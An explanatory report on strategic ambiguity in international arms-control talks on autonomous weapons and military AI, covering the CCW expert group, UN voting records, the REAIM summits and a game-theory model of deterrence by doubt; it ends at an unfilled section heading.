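# Why states keep strategic ambiguity in AI arms control forums

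## Where do states discuss AI weapons, and what are they asked to decide?

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have argued since 2013 over whether such weapons need new international rules, mostly at the United Nations in Geneva, where official texts call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Since 2023, many of the same governments have also met outside the UN, at summits on military uses of artificial intelligence. Governments have agreed on principles, draft wording and further talks, but not on a treaty, partly because the United States and Russia openly oppose a binding one. Many other states, including some heavily armed ones, have never made clear which rules they would accept.

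### Which weapons the talks are about

A person operating a remotely piloted drone watches the camera feed, chooses the target and fires, whereas an autonomous weapon uses its sensors and software to choose the target and fire by itself. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, sorts weapons by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", someone must approve each use of lethal force. With a human "on the loop", someone watches and can step in. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene after activation. Some weapons can work in more than one of these modes, which is partly why autonomous weapons are hard to define.

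A weapon can be autonomous without AI by following a fixed sequence of steps, as Creutz notes of Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear attack. In 2012, campaigners calling for a treaty saw sentry guns and the automatic guns that defend ships at close range as forerunners of autonomous weapons.

Some armies use AI only to propose targets, such as a person or a building, and an officer decides whether to attack. Such a system is not an autonomous weapon because a human makes the final decision, though an officer who quickly approves a long list may contribute little to it. The distinction is disputed in practice. Debates about autonomous weapons often turn to Lavender, an AI-assisted system that Israel used to identify suspected Hamas fighters, and to the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that allegedly hunted down fighters in Libya in 2020. According to Creutz, the states and companies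 that develop such systems seem unwilling to say whether these cases count as autonomous weapons. As of May 2026, it was unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon had ever killed anyone in battle.

### The forums

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised autonomous weapons at the Human Rights Council in 2013 and urged states to halt development at home while they discussed the issue. States preferred to treat it as a matter of arms control and, at the suggestion of Brazil and France, took it up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) observe in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that the choice of forum also narrowed the subject. CCW talks deal with certain rules of international humanitarian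 law, which protects civilians and limits the methods of war. Most states think that questions such as an arms race or accidental escalation belong elsewhere.

The CCW has 128 parties, among them the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The convention itself is a framework, and its working rules are in separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon, such as landmines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. States agreed to ban blinding lasers before armies had brought them into general use. Chile, Costa Rica and China have all cited that ban as a precedent, according to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of 97 countries' positions. The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal by objecting.

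States have done the detailed work in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) since 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every party to the treaty. Other states, international organisations and civil society groups attend as observers, who may speak but do not take part in consensus decisions.

What a state commits to in Geneva depends on the stage of the talks. A state that joins consensus on a GGE report takes on no new legal duty. Shortly before the group adopted its final report in September 2026, Türkiye's delegate put on record that the text neither created obligations nor altered existing ones. A state that agrees to a mandate, the decision that sets the group's next task, commits itself to more meetings on stated terms. Only a protocol would make law, and it would bind only the states that then chose to join it.

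One of the GGE's two main products is the set of eleven guiding principles it adopted in 2019. In them, the group affirmed, among other things, that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The group did not settle at the time whether a treaty, a political declaration or neither should follow.

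The other product is the rolling text, a draft of "elements of an instrument" that the chair revised after each round of comments. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, described its history to a preparatory meeting in September 2026 (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). He proposed the text at the second session of 2024, as a synthesis of what states had already put forward. The group then worked through it over two and a half years, under a mandate to formulate elements "without prejudging" the nature of the instrument. By December 2025 it had five parts: a description of the weapons, the law that already applies, prohibitions and requirements for human control, precautions such as testing and legal review, and responsibility for what the weapons do. The group treated every part as provisional until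 it had agreed on the whole text. It adopted the final version by consensus, although Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and basic changes at the last minute.

All 193 UN member states can vote in New York, whether or not they belong to the CCW. Drafts go first to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. Both decide by majority, so no state can block a text alone. A "yes" vote is not legally binding, because Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations. In its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. In its next, a year later, it convened informal consultations, which were held in May 2025 and which states designed to support the GGE, not replace it. Support is wide, with 163 states voting for a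 resolution on 29 October 2026 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), but states that vote in favour are supporting discussion and reports.

The Netherlands and South Korea launched the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. The summits cover military AI in general, including the advisory systems that fall outside the GGE's remit. The hosts decide whom to invite, and they did not invite Russia in 2023 or 2024. States that supported the 2024 Blueprint for Action affirmed that military AI must comply with international law. Blanchard and Goussac point out that, beyond this, these states committed only to "engaging in further discussions and to promoting dialogue".

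The United States runs a separate process under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. States that endorse the declaration make a political promise about good practice but take on no legal obligation. Only they may join the follow-up meetings, which mostly help like-minded governments build capacity. Russia can veto decisions in Geneva and vote in New York, but it has not taken part in the American meetings or the first two REAIM summits.

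| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Heyns raises the subject at the Human Rights Council; CCW parties agree to discuss it |
| 2014 | Experts hold the first informal CCW meeting on autonomous weapons |
| December 2016 | CCW parties set up the GGE |
| 2019 | The GGE adopts eleven guiding principles |
| 2023 | The Netherlands hosts the first REAIM summit; the United States launches its political declaration |
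| December 2023 | The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on autonomous weapons |
| 2024 | The GGE begins work on the rolling text |
| May 2025 | States hold the Assembly's informal consultations in New York |
| 4 September 2026 | The GGE adopts its final report by consensus |
| 21 November 2026 | The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ends with a new two-year mandate for the GGE |

### Four questions

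Blanchard and Goussac, who interviewed diplomats from every UN regional group, write that governments weigh finer distinctions than whether to negotiate a treaty, but rarely voice them in the meetings. A full position would answer four questions, and a state can be precise on one and vague on another.

The first question is how to define an autonomous weapon, because the other rules apply only to weapons that meet the definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, includes any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025), an analysis by two legal scholars, compares this with an early version of the rolling text, which covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. By December 2025 the phrase in the GGE on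 LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was "identify, select, and engage". On a strict reading, a weapon that chooses among targets a person has already identified could meet the earlier definition but not the later one.

The final version of September 2026 characterizes an autonomous weapon by what a system "is capable of". In den Bosch explained, in another United Nations transcript, that the group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. A state therefore cannot take a weapon out of the definition by arguing that its designers meant it for something else. He also recorded that a particular enemy formation picked out by a commander is a "specific group of targets", but that if the commander names only a category and the machine decides which objects within it to strike, the machine remains an autonomous weapon. He called the result a working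 characterization, and the paragraph leaves room for later changes.

Human control, as states use the term, means that people exercise judgement over the use of force and can intervene in it. Nearly every state supports it in some form, but states disagree about how much of it the rules should require. Austria's delegate said in September 2026 that humans must always remain in control. At the same meeting, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law but said that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. The United States rejects any fixed level of human judgement for all situations.

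The December 2025 text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed what this might involve. Commanders would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The system could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. Someone would have to be able to deactivate it in time, or it would need a mechanism to shut down or destroy itself. A state can endorse the phrase without accepting any particular item on the list.

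States fall into three camps on what to ban and what to regulate, according to an analysis published by the Lieber Institute. Some, such as Serbia and Kiribati, want to prohibit autonomous weapons outright. Israel, Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient. A large middle group, including Austria, France, Germany and the Netherlands, favours a two-tier approach, which would ban the weapons and uses that could never be lawful and set limits and requirements for the rest.

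States that agree on two tiers must still decide which weapons belong in each. The rolling text prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed this and also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk striking civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also wanted to restrict the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, is a lawful target only while it carries troops, and a machine might strike it after it has returned to its ordinary route.

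The last question is whether the rules should be legally binding. A binding instrument would be a treaty or a new CCW protocol. A political declaration or code of conduct would state expectations that no court could enforce. A third option is a document that explains how existing law applies. This choice is separate from the one about bans. Blanchard and Goussac note that the two-tier structure fits an instrument that describes existing law just as well as one that creates new law. Two governments can therefore both support "the two-tier approach" while one wants a treaty and the other wants no new obligations. In November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties told the GGE to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting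 is done.

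## What is strategic ambiguity, and how can it be told from refusal or indecision?

In November 2026, the CCW parties jointly put off the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework. A single government can also leave that question open by not saying which of the two it would accept. Diplomats and scholars call both "ambiguity", but the two benefit different people and leave different people uncertain.

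Strategic ambiguity is a position that a state could make clear but deliberately leaves unclear because doing so serves its interests. The best-known case is American policy on Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act commits the United States to keeping the capacity to defend the island but does not require it to use that capacity, as the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan Defense and Military Issues* (2026) explains. In May 2026, Xi Jinping asked Donald Trump whether he would defend Taiwan against a Chinese attack. Trump replied, "I don't talk about that", according to *Trump won't commit to arms sale to Taiwan* (Bruce, Mistry and colleagues, 2026). He added that he was the only person who knew, Hunnicutt (2026) reported for Reuters.

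Washington's ambiguity over Taiwan leaves both Beijing and Taipei unsure what it would do. Supporters think this doubt restrains both governments and gives Taiwan a reason to spend more on its own defence, the Congressional Research Service notes. It also lets Washington lean one way or the other as events require, which a binding commitment would prevent, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Critics answer that a stronger China needs a plainer warning. They can point to July 1914, when, as Benson recounts in *Constructing International Security*, Britain's foreign secretary would neither promise Germany neutrality nor give France and Russia a firm guarantee. Benson notes that many people have blamed this vagueness for the war.

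Constructive ambiguity is wording that parties agree to leave open so that each can accept the same text. After the Six-Day War of 1967, the UN Security Council called on Israel to withdraw its forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French version refers to "the" occupied territories, which suggests all of them, while the English can be read as meaning only some. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) cites a French legal scholar's account that some delegates would accept only the French text and others only the English, which made the mismatch necessary for the resolution to pass.

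Here the negotiators usually know what the others mean. The public at home is more likely to be misled, because each government can report a success. Byers's main case is Resolution 1441, which the Council adopted unanimously in November 2002 to force Iraq to disarm. It threatened "serious consequences" but left out the phrase the Council normally uses to authorise force. The United States and Britain invaded four months later, claiming that the resolution authorised them to do so, which France and Russia denied. Byers thinks all four governments had expected this. According to press reports he cites, the French ambassador in Washington urged the Americans before the invasion to drop their attempt at a second resolution, and France advised them through other diplomatic channels to rely on their own reading of the first.

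Byers argues that the open wording served every member of the Council. Britain's government could tell sceptical voters that the war was not plainly illegal, while France and Russia delayed the war and kept their legal objections. But *Against clarity again with some Stebbing*, an essay on Dražen Pehar's defence of diplomatic ambiguity, concedes that a stronger or better-informed party can exploit open wording. Byers's own example of wording that favours one side is a clause in the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property, which lets states refuse patents on plants but obliges them to protect plant varieties. Because the whole agreement aims at stronger protection, he expects later talks to favour the states that want patents.

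YaleGlobal's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* advises governments to practise ambiguity with their counterparts rather than alone. In Geneva, shared and unilateral ambiguity are hard to tell apart, because a phrase such as "context-appropriate human judgement and control" lets the whole group agree and also protects any member that has decided to accept no limits.

### Three other reasons for an unclear position

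Some vague statements are polite refusals. Kania reported in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that the American and British militaries considered a ban "premature". Taken alone, the word suggests that a ban might be acceptable later. But both governments had also explicitly rejected proposals for one, so nobody following the talks had reason to doubt their position. A polite refusal is ambiguous only if listeners cannot tell that it is a refusal.

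Other governments have not decided. The foreign ministry may want a treaty that the defence ministry opposes, or nobody in the capital may have studied the subject. A government that used to be deliberately vague can also become undecided. Jacques deLisle's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026), written in July after the Beijing summit and a run of visits by Taiwanese politicians, describes an "unstrategic ambiguity" in American commitments to Taiwan. Trump's reply to Xi fits the old policy word for word, but deLisle argues that the surrounding events had produced confusion about whether there was still a policy behind it.

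Strategic ambiguity is hardest to tell from ordinary bargaining. Negotiators hide the least they would accept, because the other side would offer no more than that. This vagueness is also deliberate and useful, so the difference is one of degree. A bargaining state still says what it wants, while a strategically ambiguous state hides whether it wants rules at all. Bargaining also ends when a state must accept or reject a final text, whereas strategic ambiguity can continue through repeated deadlines. That difference is harder to check under the GGE's new mandate, because no state has to accept or reject a binding protocol before 2028.

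### A test in four questions

Direct evidence of motive is rare. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites a case in which Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, then rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies. Records of such discussions seldom become public while a government is in power. For most states, the evidence is what they say, how they vote and what they build, and four questions help to sort it.

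One test for strategic ambiguity is whether the state is able to be clear. A delegation that attends every session, brings lawyers and military engineers, and submits its own papers has the means to state a position. The best sign of this ability is that the state is precise on related questions. If a government has detailed views on how to define an autonomous weapon but none on whether the rules should be legally binding, lack of expertise does not explain the gap.

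A state that is deliberately ambiguous tends to give the same vague answer whenever it is asked directly, while an undecided government's answers tend to vary with the speaker. Silence in a general debate is weak evidence, since most delegations say little. Replies to the Secretary-General's requests for national views, answers to other delegates' questions, and explanations of votes are better evidence. For example, President Biden said several times that the United States would defend Taiwan, and each time the White House announced that policy had not changed. This repeated return to the same position suggests that the ambiguity was deliberate.

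One possible sign of strategic ambiguity is that a state's texts, votes and weapons programmes are inconsistent. On 13 April 2018, Kania reports, China's delegation in Geneva said it wished to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. The same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. Kania is rightly careful about the motive. China's paper that month defined the weapons so narrowly that a ban might have left its swarms untouched, in which case the two announcements did not conflict. She also allows for a disconnect between the diplomats and the armed forces. Such a mismatch shows that someone who heard only the diplomats would be misled, but it does not by itself show that anyone planned it.

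A state's willingness to say what would change its position can help distinguish strategic ambiguity from indecision or bargaining. An undecided government can ask for more study, and a bargaining one can state its terms, for example that its rival must join. A state that benefits from keeping others unsure of its position has reason to do neither, because others could meet any condition it names.

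| Question | Strategic ambiguity | Polite refusal | Indecision | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able to be clear? | Yes | Yes | Often not, or ministries disagree | Yes |
| Vague when asked directly? | Yes, in the same words each time | No, the answer is no | Yes, but answers vary or never come | Clear about aims, vague about concessions |
| Texts, votes and programmes diverge? | Often | Little | Sometimes, by accident | Sometimes |
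| Says what would change its mind? | No | Says little would | Asks for time or information | Yes, offers trades |

Merland, an invented country, exports drones. It has sent a lawyer and two officers to every GGE session since 2017 and has submitted three detailed papers on definitions. It votes for every General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Its army has ordered a munition that circles an area and picks its own targets. When the Secretary-General asked for views, Merland replied that it supported "continued discussion of all options". When an Austrian delegate asked whether it would accept a binding protocol, its ambassador repeated the phrase. Merland has never named a condition for joining.

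Merland is probably being strategically ambiguous. The repeated sentence is the strongest evidence, because the same delegation speaks precisely about definitions. The vote and the munition are weaker evidence, since a "yes" in New York commits Merland only to more discussion. If the ambassador had said that Merland would sign once its larger neighbour did, bargaining would explain the record better. If Merland had explained its votes by saying that existing law is enough, its position would be a refusal. If a leaked memo showed the foreign and defence ministers deadlocked over the munition, indecision would explain the same public record. The test cannot rule out such a deadlock from public sources, so it can only show which explanation is more likely.

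### A formal model: doubt as a substitute for weapons

Game theorists have formally modeled how a state can benefit from being unclear. In Joel Sobel's 1992 model, each country's strength is fixed, and doubt protects the weak from attack. In Baliga and Sjöström's later model, the weak country can choose whether to arm. The two players are A, a big power that everyone knows is armed, and B, a small power that starts without advanced weapons.

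1. A privately learns how much it would gain from attacking, an amount *a* that may be negative. B privately learns whether it is "normal" or "crazy". A crazy B is not irrational, but it might, for instance, pass weapons to terrorists.
2. A may send B a message, which costs nothing and binds nobody.
3. B decides whether to invest in weapons, at a cost *k*. Investment succeeds with probability σ, and only B sees the result.
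4. B decides whether to admit inspectors, who are cheap and never wrong.
5. A decides whether to attack.

B therefore has two secrets. Whether it is armed is "hard" information, which an inspector can verify. Whether it is crazy is "soft" information, which nobody can. The payoffs, before the costs of investment and inspection, are these:

| | B is armed | B is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | A gets *a* − *c*; B gets −α + γ | A gets *a*; B gets −α |
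| A does not attack | A gets −*d*; B gets 0 if normal, more if crazy | Both get 0 |

Here *c* is the damage B's weapons do to an attacker, α is B's loss from being attacked, and γ is the part of that loss that the weapons offset. A loses *d* from living beside an armed B, and *d* is larger if B is crazy. Depending on these payoffs, A can be one of three types. A dove (*a* below zero) does not want to attack an unarmed B. A hawk attacks B even if B is armed. An opportunist attacks B if B is unarmed, but does not attack if B is armed and probably normal.

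If A always finds out whether B is armed, opportunists attack whenever B is unarmed. B therefore has a strong reason to invest in weapons, and in this equilibrium it always does. If B never admits inspectors, opportunists cannot tell whether it is armed, and some do not attack, which the paper calls "deterrence by doubt". This partly protects an unarmed B without the expense of weapons, so B has less reason to invest in them.

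For a normal B, weapons are useful only if A attacks, when they are worth γ. Investing is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of attack exceeds κ = *k*/(σγ), where *k* is the cost of arming and σ is the chance that it succeeds. If B invests only some of the time, the probability of attack must equal κ exactly. This determines how often B must invest to keep A in doubt.

Some illustrative numbers, not from the paper, show the effect. Suppose *a* is equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and 5, *c* is 4, and *d* is 1 for a normal B and 6 for a crazy one. One B in ten is crazy, half of all investments succeed, and α is 1.05 times γ. With these numbers, half of all possible As are doves, a quarter are opportunists and a quarter hawks.

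| Adjusted cost of arming (κ) | Normal B invests, if A can see | Normal B invests, if A is in doubt | Which types of A prefer doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 100% | No opportunist does |
| 0.40 | 100% | 81% | Hawks, doves and some opportunists |
| 0.47 | 100% | 30% | All |

In the last row, the chance that B ends up armed falls from 50% to about 18%, counting the crazy type, which always invests. When arming is cheap, B arms anyway, and doubt only deprives opportunists of information. When arming costs even more than in the last row, the usual argument for inspections is right, because a normal B that could hide nothing would not arm, and A gains nothing by letting it hide.

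An armed B stays silent about its weapons because A would take an announcement as a sign that B is crazy, and would be more likely to attack. But silence leads some opportunists to risk attacking a B that is in fact armed, and these mistakes can leave the small power worse off than full disclosure would, even while the big power gains.

In a third equilibrium, the free message that opportunists send at step 2 is a tough one, in effect a demand for inspections, because they would use the answer. Doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message, because neither would change its plans on learning whether B is armed and both would rather B stayed unarmed. This equilibrium exists only if hawks are not too common relative to doves, since B would otherwise distrust the conciliatory message.

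### What carries over to rules on autonomous weapons

The model is about hidden weapons, while the puzzle in Geneva is about hidden positions on rules. The autonomous weapons debate is in some respects the reverse of the model, since China's air force advertised its swarm contest while the position of China's diplomats stayed obscure. Baliga and Sjöström set aside benefits that require others to know about a weapon, such as prestige, and they acknowledge that doubt would not survive if those benefits were large. Export sales are another such benefit, because a state that wants to sell drones abroad has to show them.

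The model's perfect inspectors also have no counterpart here. Inspecting the hardware may not show whether a weapon is autonomous, since some weapons can work in more than one mode. A position on rules cannot be inspected at all, because it is soft information, like B's temperament. Big powers also don't usually threaten to invade smaller ones over autonomous drones, and several of the states with unclear positions are big powers themselves. The cost condition gives no clear prediction, because autonomy is far cheaper to build than a nuclear bomb, which lowers κ, but also less decisive in war, which raises κ.

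*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, a later model, gives a state two opponents, one inclined to attack if the state looks weak and the other if it seems to be growing strong. The paper derives conditions under which saying nothing is the best response to both. The two-opponent setup is closer to the position of a government facing a rival, an ally and its own voters, although the secret is still military strength.

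Two parts of the argument do carry over. First, a state may hide a fact because of what others would infer about its character. If a government openly rejected every limit on autonomous weapons, for example, others would suspect that it meant to use them without restraint. Second, doves and hawks can have reason to say the same friendly thing. By analogy, a state that would accept strict rules may welcome "continued discussion" because it hopes for a treaty, while a state that would accept none may welcome it because talking commits it to nothing. If so, conciliatory statements are weak evidence of a state's position, and votes, endorsements and explanations of vote are better evidence.

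## What do voting and endorsement records show?

UN member states have voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and many have also endorsed, or declined to endorse, texts on military AI at summits outside the UN. These records clearly show which states object to the UN taking up the subject. They show much less about which rules a state would accept, because the sponsors of the resolutions asked for so little that nearly every government could vote yes.

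### Four years of votes on autonomous weapons

On 1 November 2023 the First Committee approved the first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which requested states' views, by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted no, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The General Assembly adopted the text on 22 December by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to the roll call in its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). Niger switched from voting no to abstaining, and Madagascar and South Sudan also abstained.

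The 2024 resolution set up the informal consultations in New York. The committee approved it by 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, and the Assembly by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it both times. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists the states that abstained in the Assembly as China, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and six eastern European states (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine).

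In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) by Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty. The Assembly vote on 1 December was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). When the committee voted again in October 2026, 163 states were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

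The roll calls don't show that support grew between 2023 and 2024, although Human Rights Watch (2024) cited the record number of yes votes in 2024 as a sign of "wide and growing" support. Of the 166 states that voted yes in December 2024, 17 had not voted a year earlier, when the Assembly met three days before Christmas and 26 states were missing. Among the states that voted both times, four moved to yes (Madagascar, Mali, Niger and the United Arab Emirates) and seven moved from yes to abstention (Nicaragua and the six eastern European states), a net loss of three yes votes.

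Support has hardly changed. In each of the six votes from 2023 to 2025, between 90 and 93 per cent of the states taking part voted yes. The annual totals mostly reflect how many delegations were present.

### Military AI and nuclear command

The First Committee also voted on two other AI texts in November 2025. In one, on military AI in general, states agreed to hold three days of informal exchanges in 2026. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives the vote as 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, compiled by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the UN, lists 163 in favour and the same numbers against and abstaining. The General Assembly adopted the text by 167 to 5. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina,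 Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

The other text covered AI in systems that warn of a nuclear attack, support the decision to respond and transmit orders. The committee approved it by 115 to 8 and the Assembly by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions each time. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it in the Assembly.

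Many more states abstained on this text partly because it contained a real demand. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urged the nuclear-armed states to publish national policies saying so. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, six voted no, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to an analysis by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. Britain, France and the United States complained that the text left out the possible benefits of AI, while Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first.

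Nuclear-armed states cast only three of the 44 abstentions, and states without nuclear weapons cast the other 41. But RSIS and *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, both describe the result as the familiar divide between states with nuclear weapons and states without them.

Many of the 41 abstaining states were probably allies that rely on another country's nuclear weapons for protection. On the same day, the Assembly passed its annual resolution in favour of the treaty banning nuclear weapons by 119 to 45, with 12 abstentions. The two resolutions had almost the same number of supporters, 119 and 118, which suggests that the usual camps had formed again. States that normally vote against the ban treaty resolution would find it awkward to vote against human control of nuclear weapons, and could abstain instead. This is an inference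 from the totals, and comparing the two roll calls could confirm or refute it.

The nuclear vote also shows how a no vote can mislead. RSIS notes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A year later, the United States voted against a text that opened with nearly the same principle, and China abstained. Neither government's stated objection was to the principle itself.

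### Twelve states, and the ones that moved

The table shows how twelve states voted in the Assembly. For 2025, the UN's summary names only the states that voted no or abstained, so "yes or absent" means a state was on neither list. Sixteen of the 193 members did not vote on autonomous weapons that year. On nuclear command, the table's abstentions are those RSIS names, and "not against" means a state voted yes, abstained or was absent.

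| State | Autonomous weapons 2023 | Autonomous weapons 2024 | Autonomous weapons 2025 | Military AI 2025 | AI in nuclear command 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No | No | No |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No | No | No |
| North Korea | Abstained | No | No | No | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Yes or absent | Abstained |
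| India | No | Abstained | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | Abstained |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | No |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Yes or absent | Not against |
| Poland | Yes | Abstained | Abstained | Yes or absent | Not against |
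| Ukraine | Yes | Abstained | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | Not against |
| *All states* | *152–4–11* | *166–3–15* | *164–6–7* | *167–5–5* | *118–9–44* |

The most important change came from the United States, which voted for the autonomous weapons resolution in 2023 and 2024 but against it in 2025. It also switched from yes to no on military AI. The autonomous weapons text had changed somewhat, since the 2025 version mentions future negotiations, but the return of Donald Trump to office in January 2025 was a far bigger change. American votes then hardened on subjects unrelated to AI.

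In 2024 the First Committee passed two resolutions on outer space without a vote, one on preventing an arms race there and the other on transparency, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*. In 2025 the United States voted against both in the General Assembly. It also went from abstaining to voting no on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. In October 2026 it cast the only vote against a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms, which had passed without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), a Japanese news report.

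The American position on an autonomous weapons treaty changed much less than the country's votes did. Human Rights Watch writes that the 2024 resolution contained no mandate for treaty negotiations because a few states, "notably the United States", had fought against one. The United States then voted for the resolution without the mandate. Its votes alone would make it look like a supporter in 2024 and an opponent in 2025, although it resisted a binding treaty in both years.

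Israel abstained in 2023 and 2024, then joined the United States in voting against the text in 2025. India voted no in 2023 and abstained in 2024, and in 2025 it neither opposed the text nor abstained. In 2023 India was the only state to vote against the paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons. It may have objected to the mention of human rights law, since it also voted against a reference to a Human Rights Council resolution. In 2025 nobody opposed the equivalent paragraph.

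Human Rights Watch's December 2024 statement recorded India's abstention, but also named India with Israel, Russia and the United States as states that had repeatedly blocked proposals in Geneva to negotiate binding rules. The abstention therefore does not show that India was moving toward supporting a treaty. India could abstain in New York, where a no vote would not have stopped anything, and still use its veto in Geneva. I would need its explanations of vote to say more.

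China abstained in all three Assembly votes on autonomous weapons, and it also abstained on nuclear command. This repeated non-committal answer fits the test for strategic ambiguity. But Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye also abstained in all three votes on autonomous weapons, and Iran gave specific reasons, at least in 2023. Its delegate objected, among other things, that the text did not define the weapons. A state can therefore abstain every time and still have a clear position that it has explained elsewhere.

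Ukraine and five other eastern European states, each bordering Russia, Belarus or Ukraine, stopped voting yes in 2024. A year later, only Poland of the six was still abstaining. Some smaller states changed their votes faster and with less apparent reason. Niger voted no in November 2023, abstained seven weeks later and voted yes the following year. Burundi voted yes twice and then joined the six opponents. These shifts are hard to read as settled policy on autonomous weapons.

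### Endorsements outside the UN

At the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023, around 60 governments endorsed a general call to action, including the United States and China. Israel attended but did not sign, and India did not sign either. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed the Blueprint for Action, again including the United States. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. According to The Runway, an Australian air force website, the two powers' weaker engagement at a recent summit presents middle powers with a strategic choice.

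More than 50 governments have endorsed the American political declaration on military AI. China, Russia and India have not.

An endorsement is in one way better evidence than a vote, because a government has to decide to put its name to a text and does not count as a supporter if it does nothing. In early 2026, 35 states signed a declaration on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, two months after 167 had voted for a resolution on the same subject in New York. Attendance explains part of the gap, since fewer than half of the UN's members went to A Coruña, but 50 of the governments that attended left without signing.

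Endorsement lists are also imperfect evidence of governments' views. Russia's absence from the first two REAIM lists is not evidence of its views, because the hosts had not invited it. A government may sign the American declaration to gain access to its follow-up meetings. China's signature in 2023 committed it to very little, so its refusal a year later does not necessarily mean that it had changed its mind about military AI. It may have been willing to sign a general call but not a more detailed text.

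### What a "yes" leaves open

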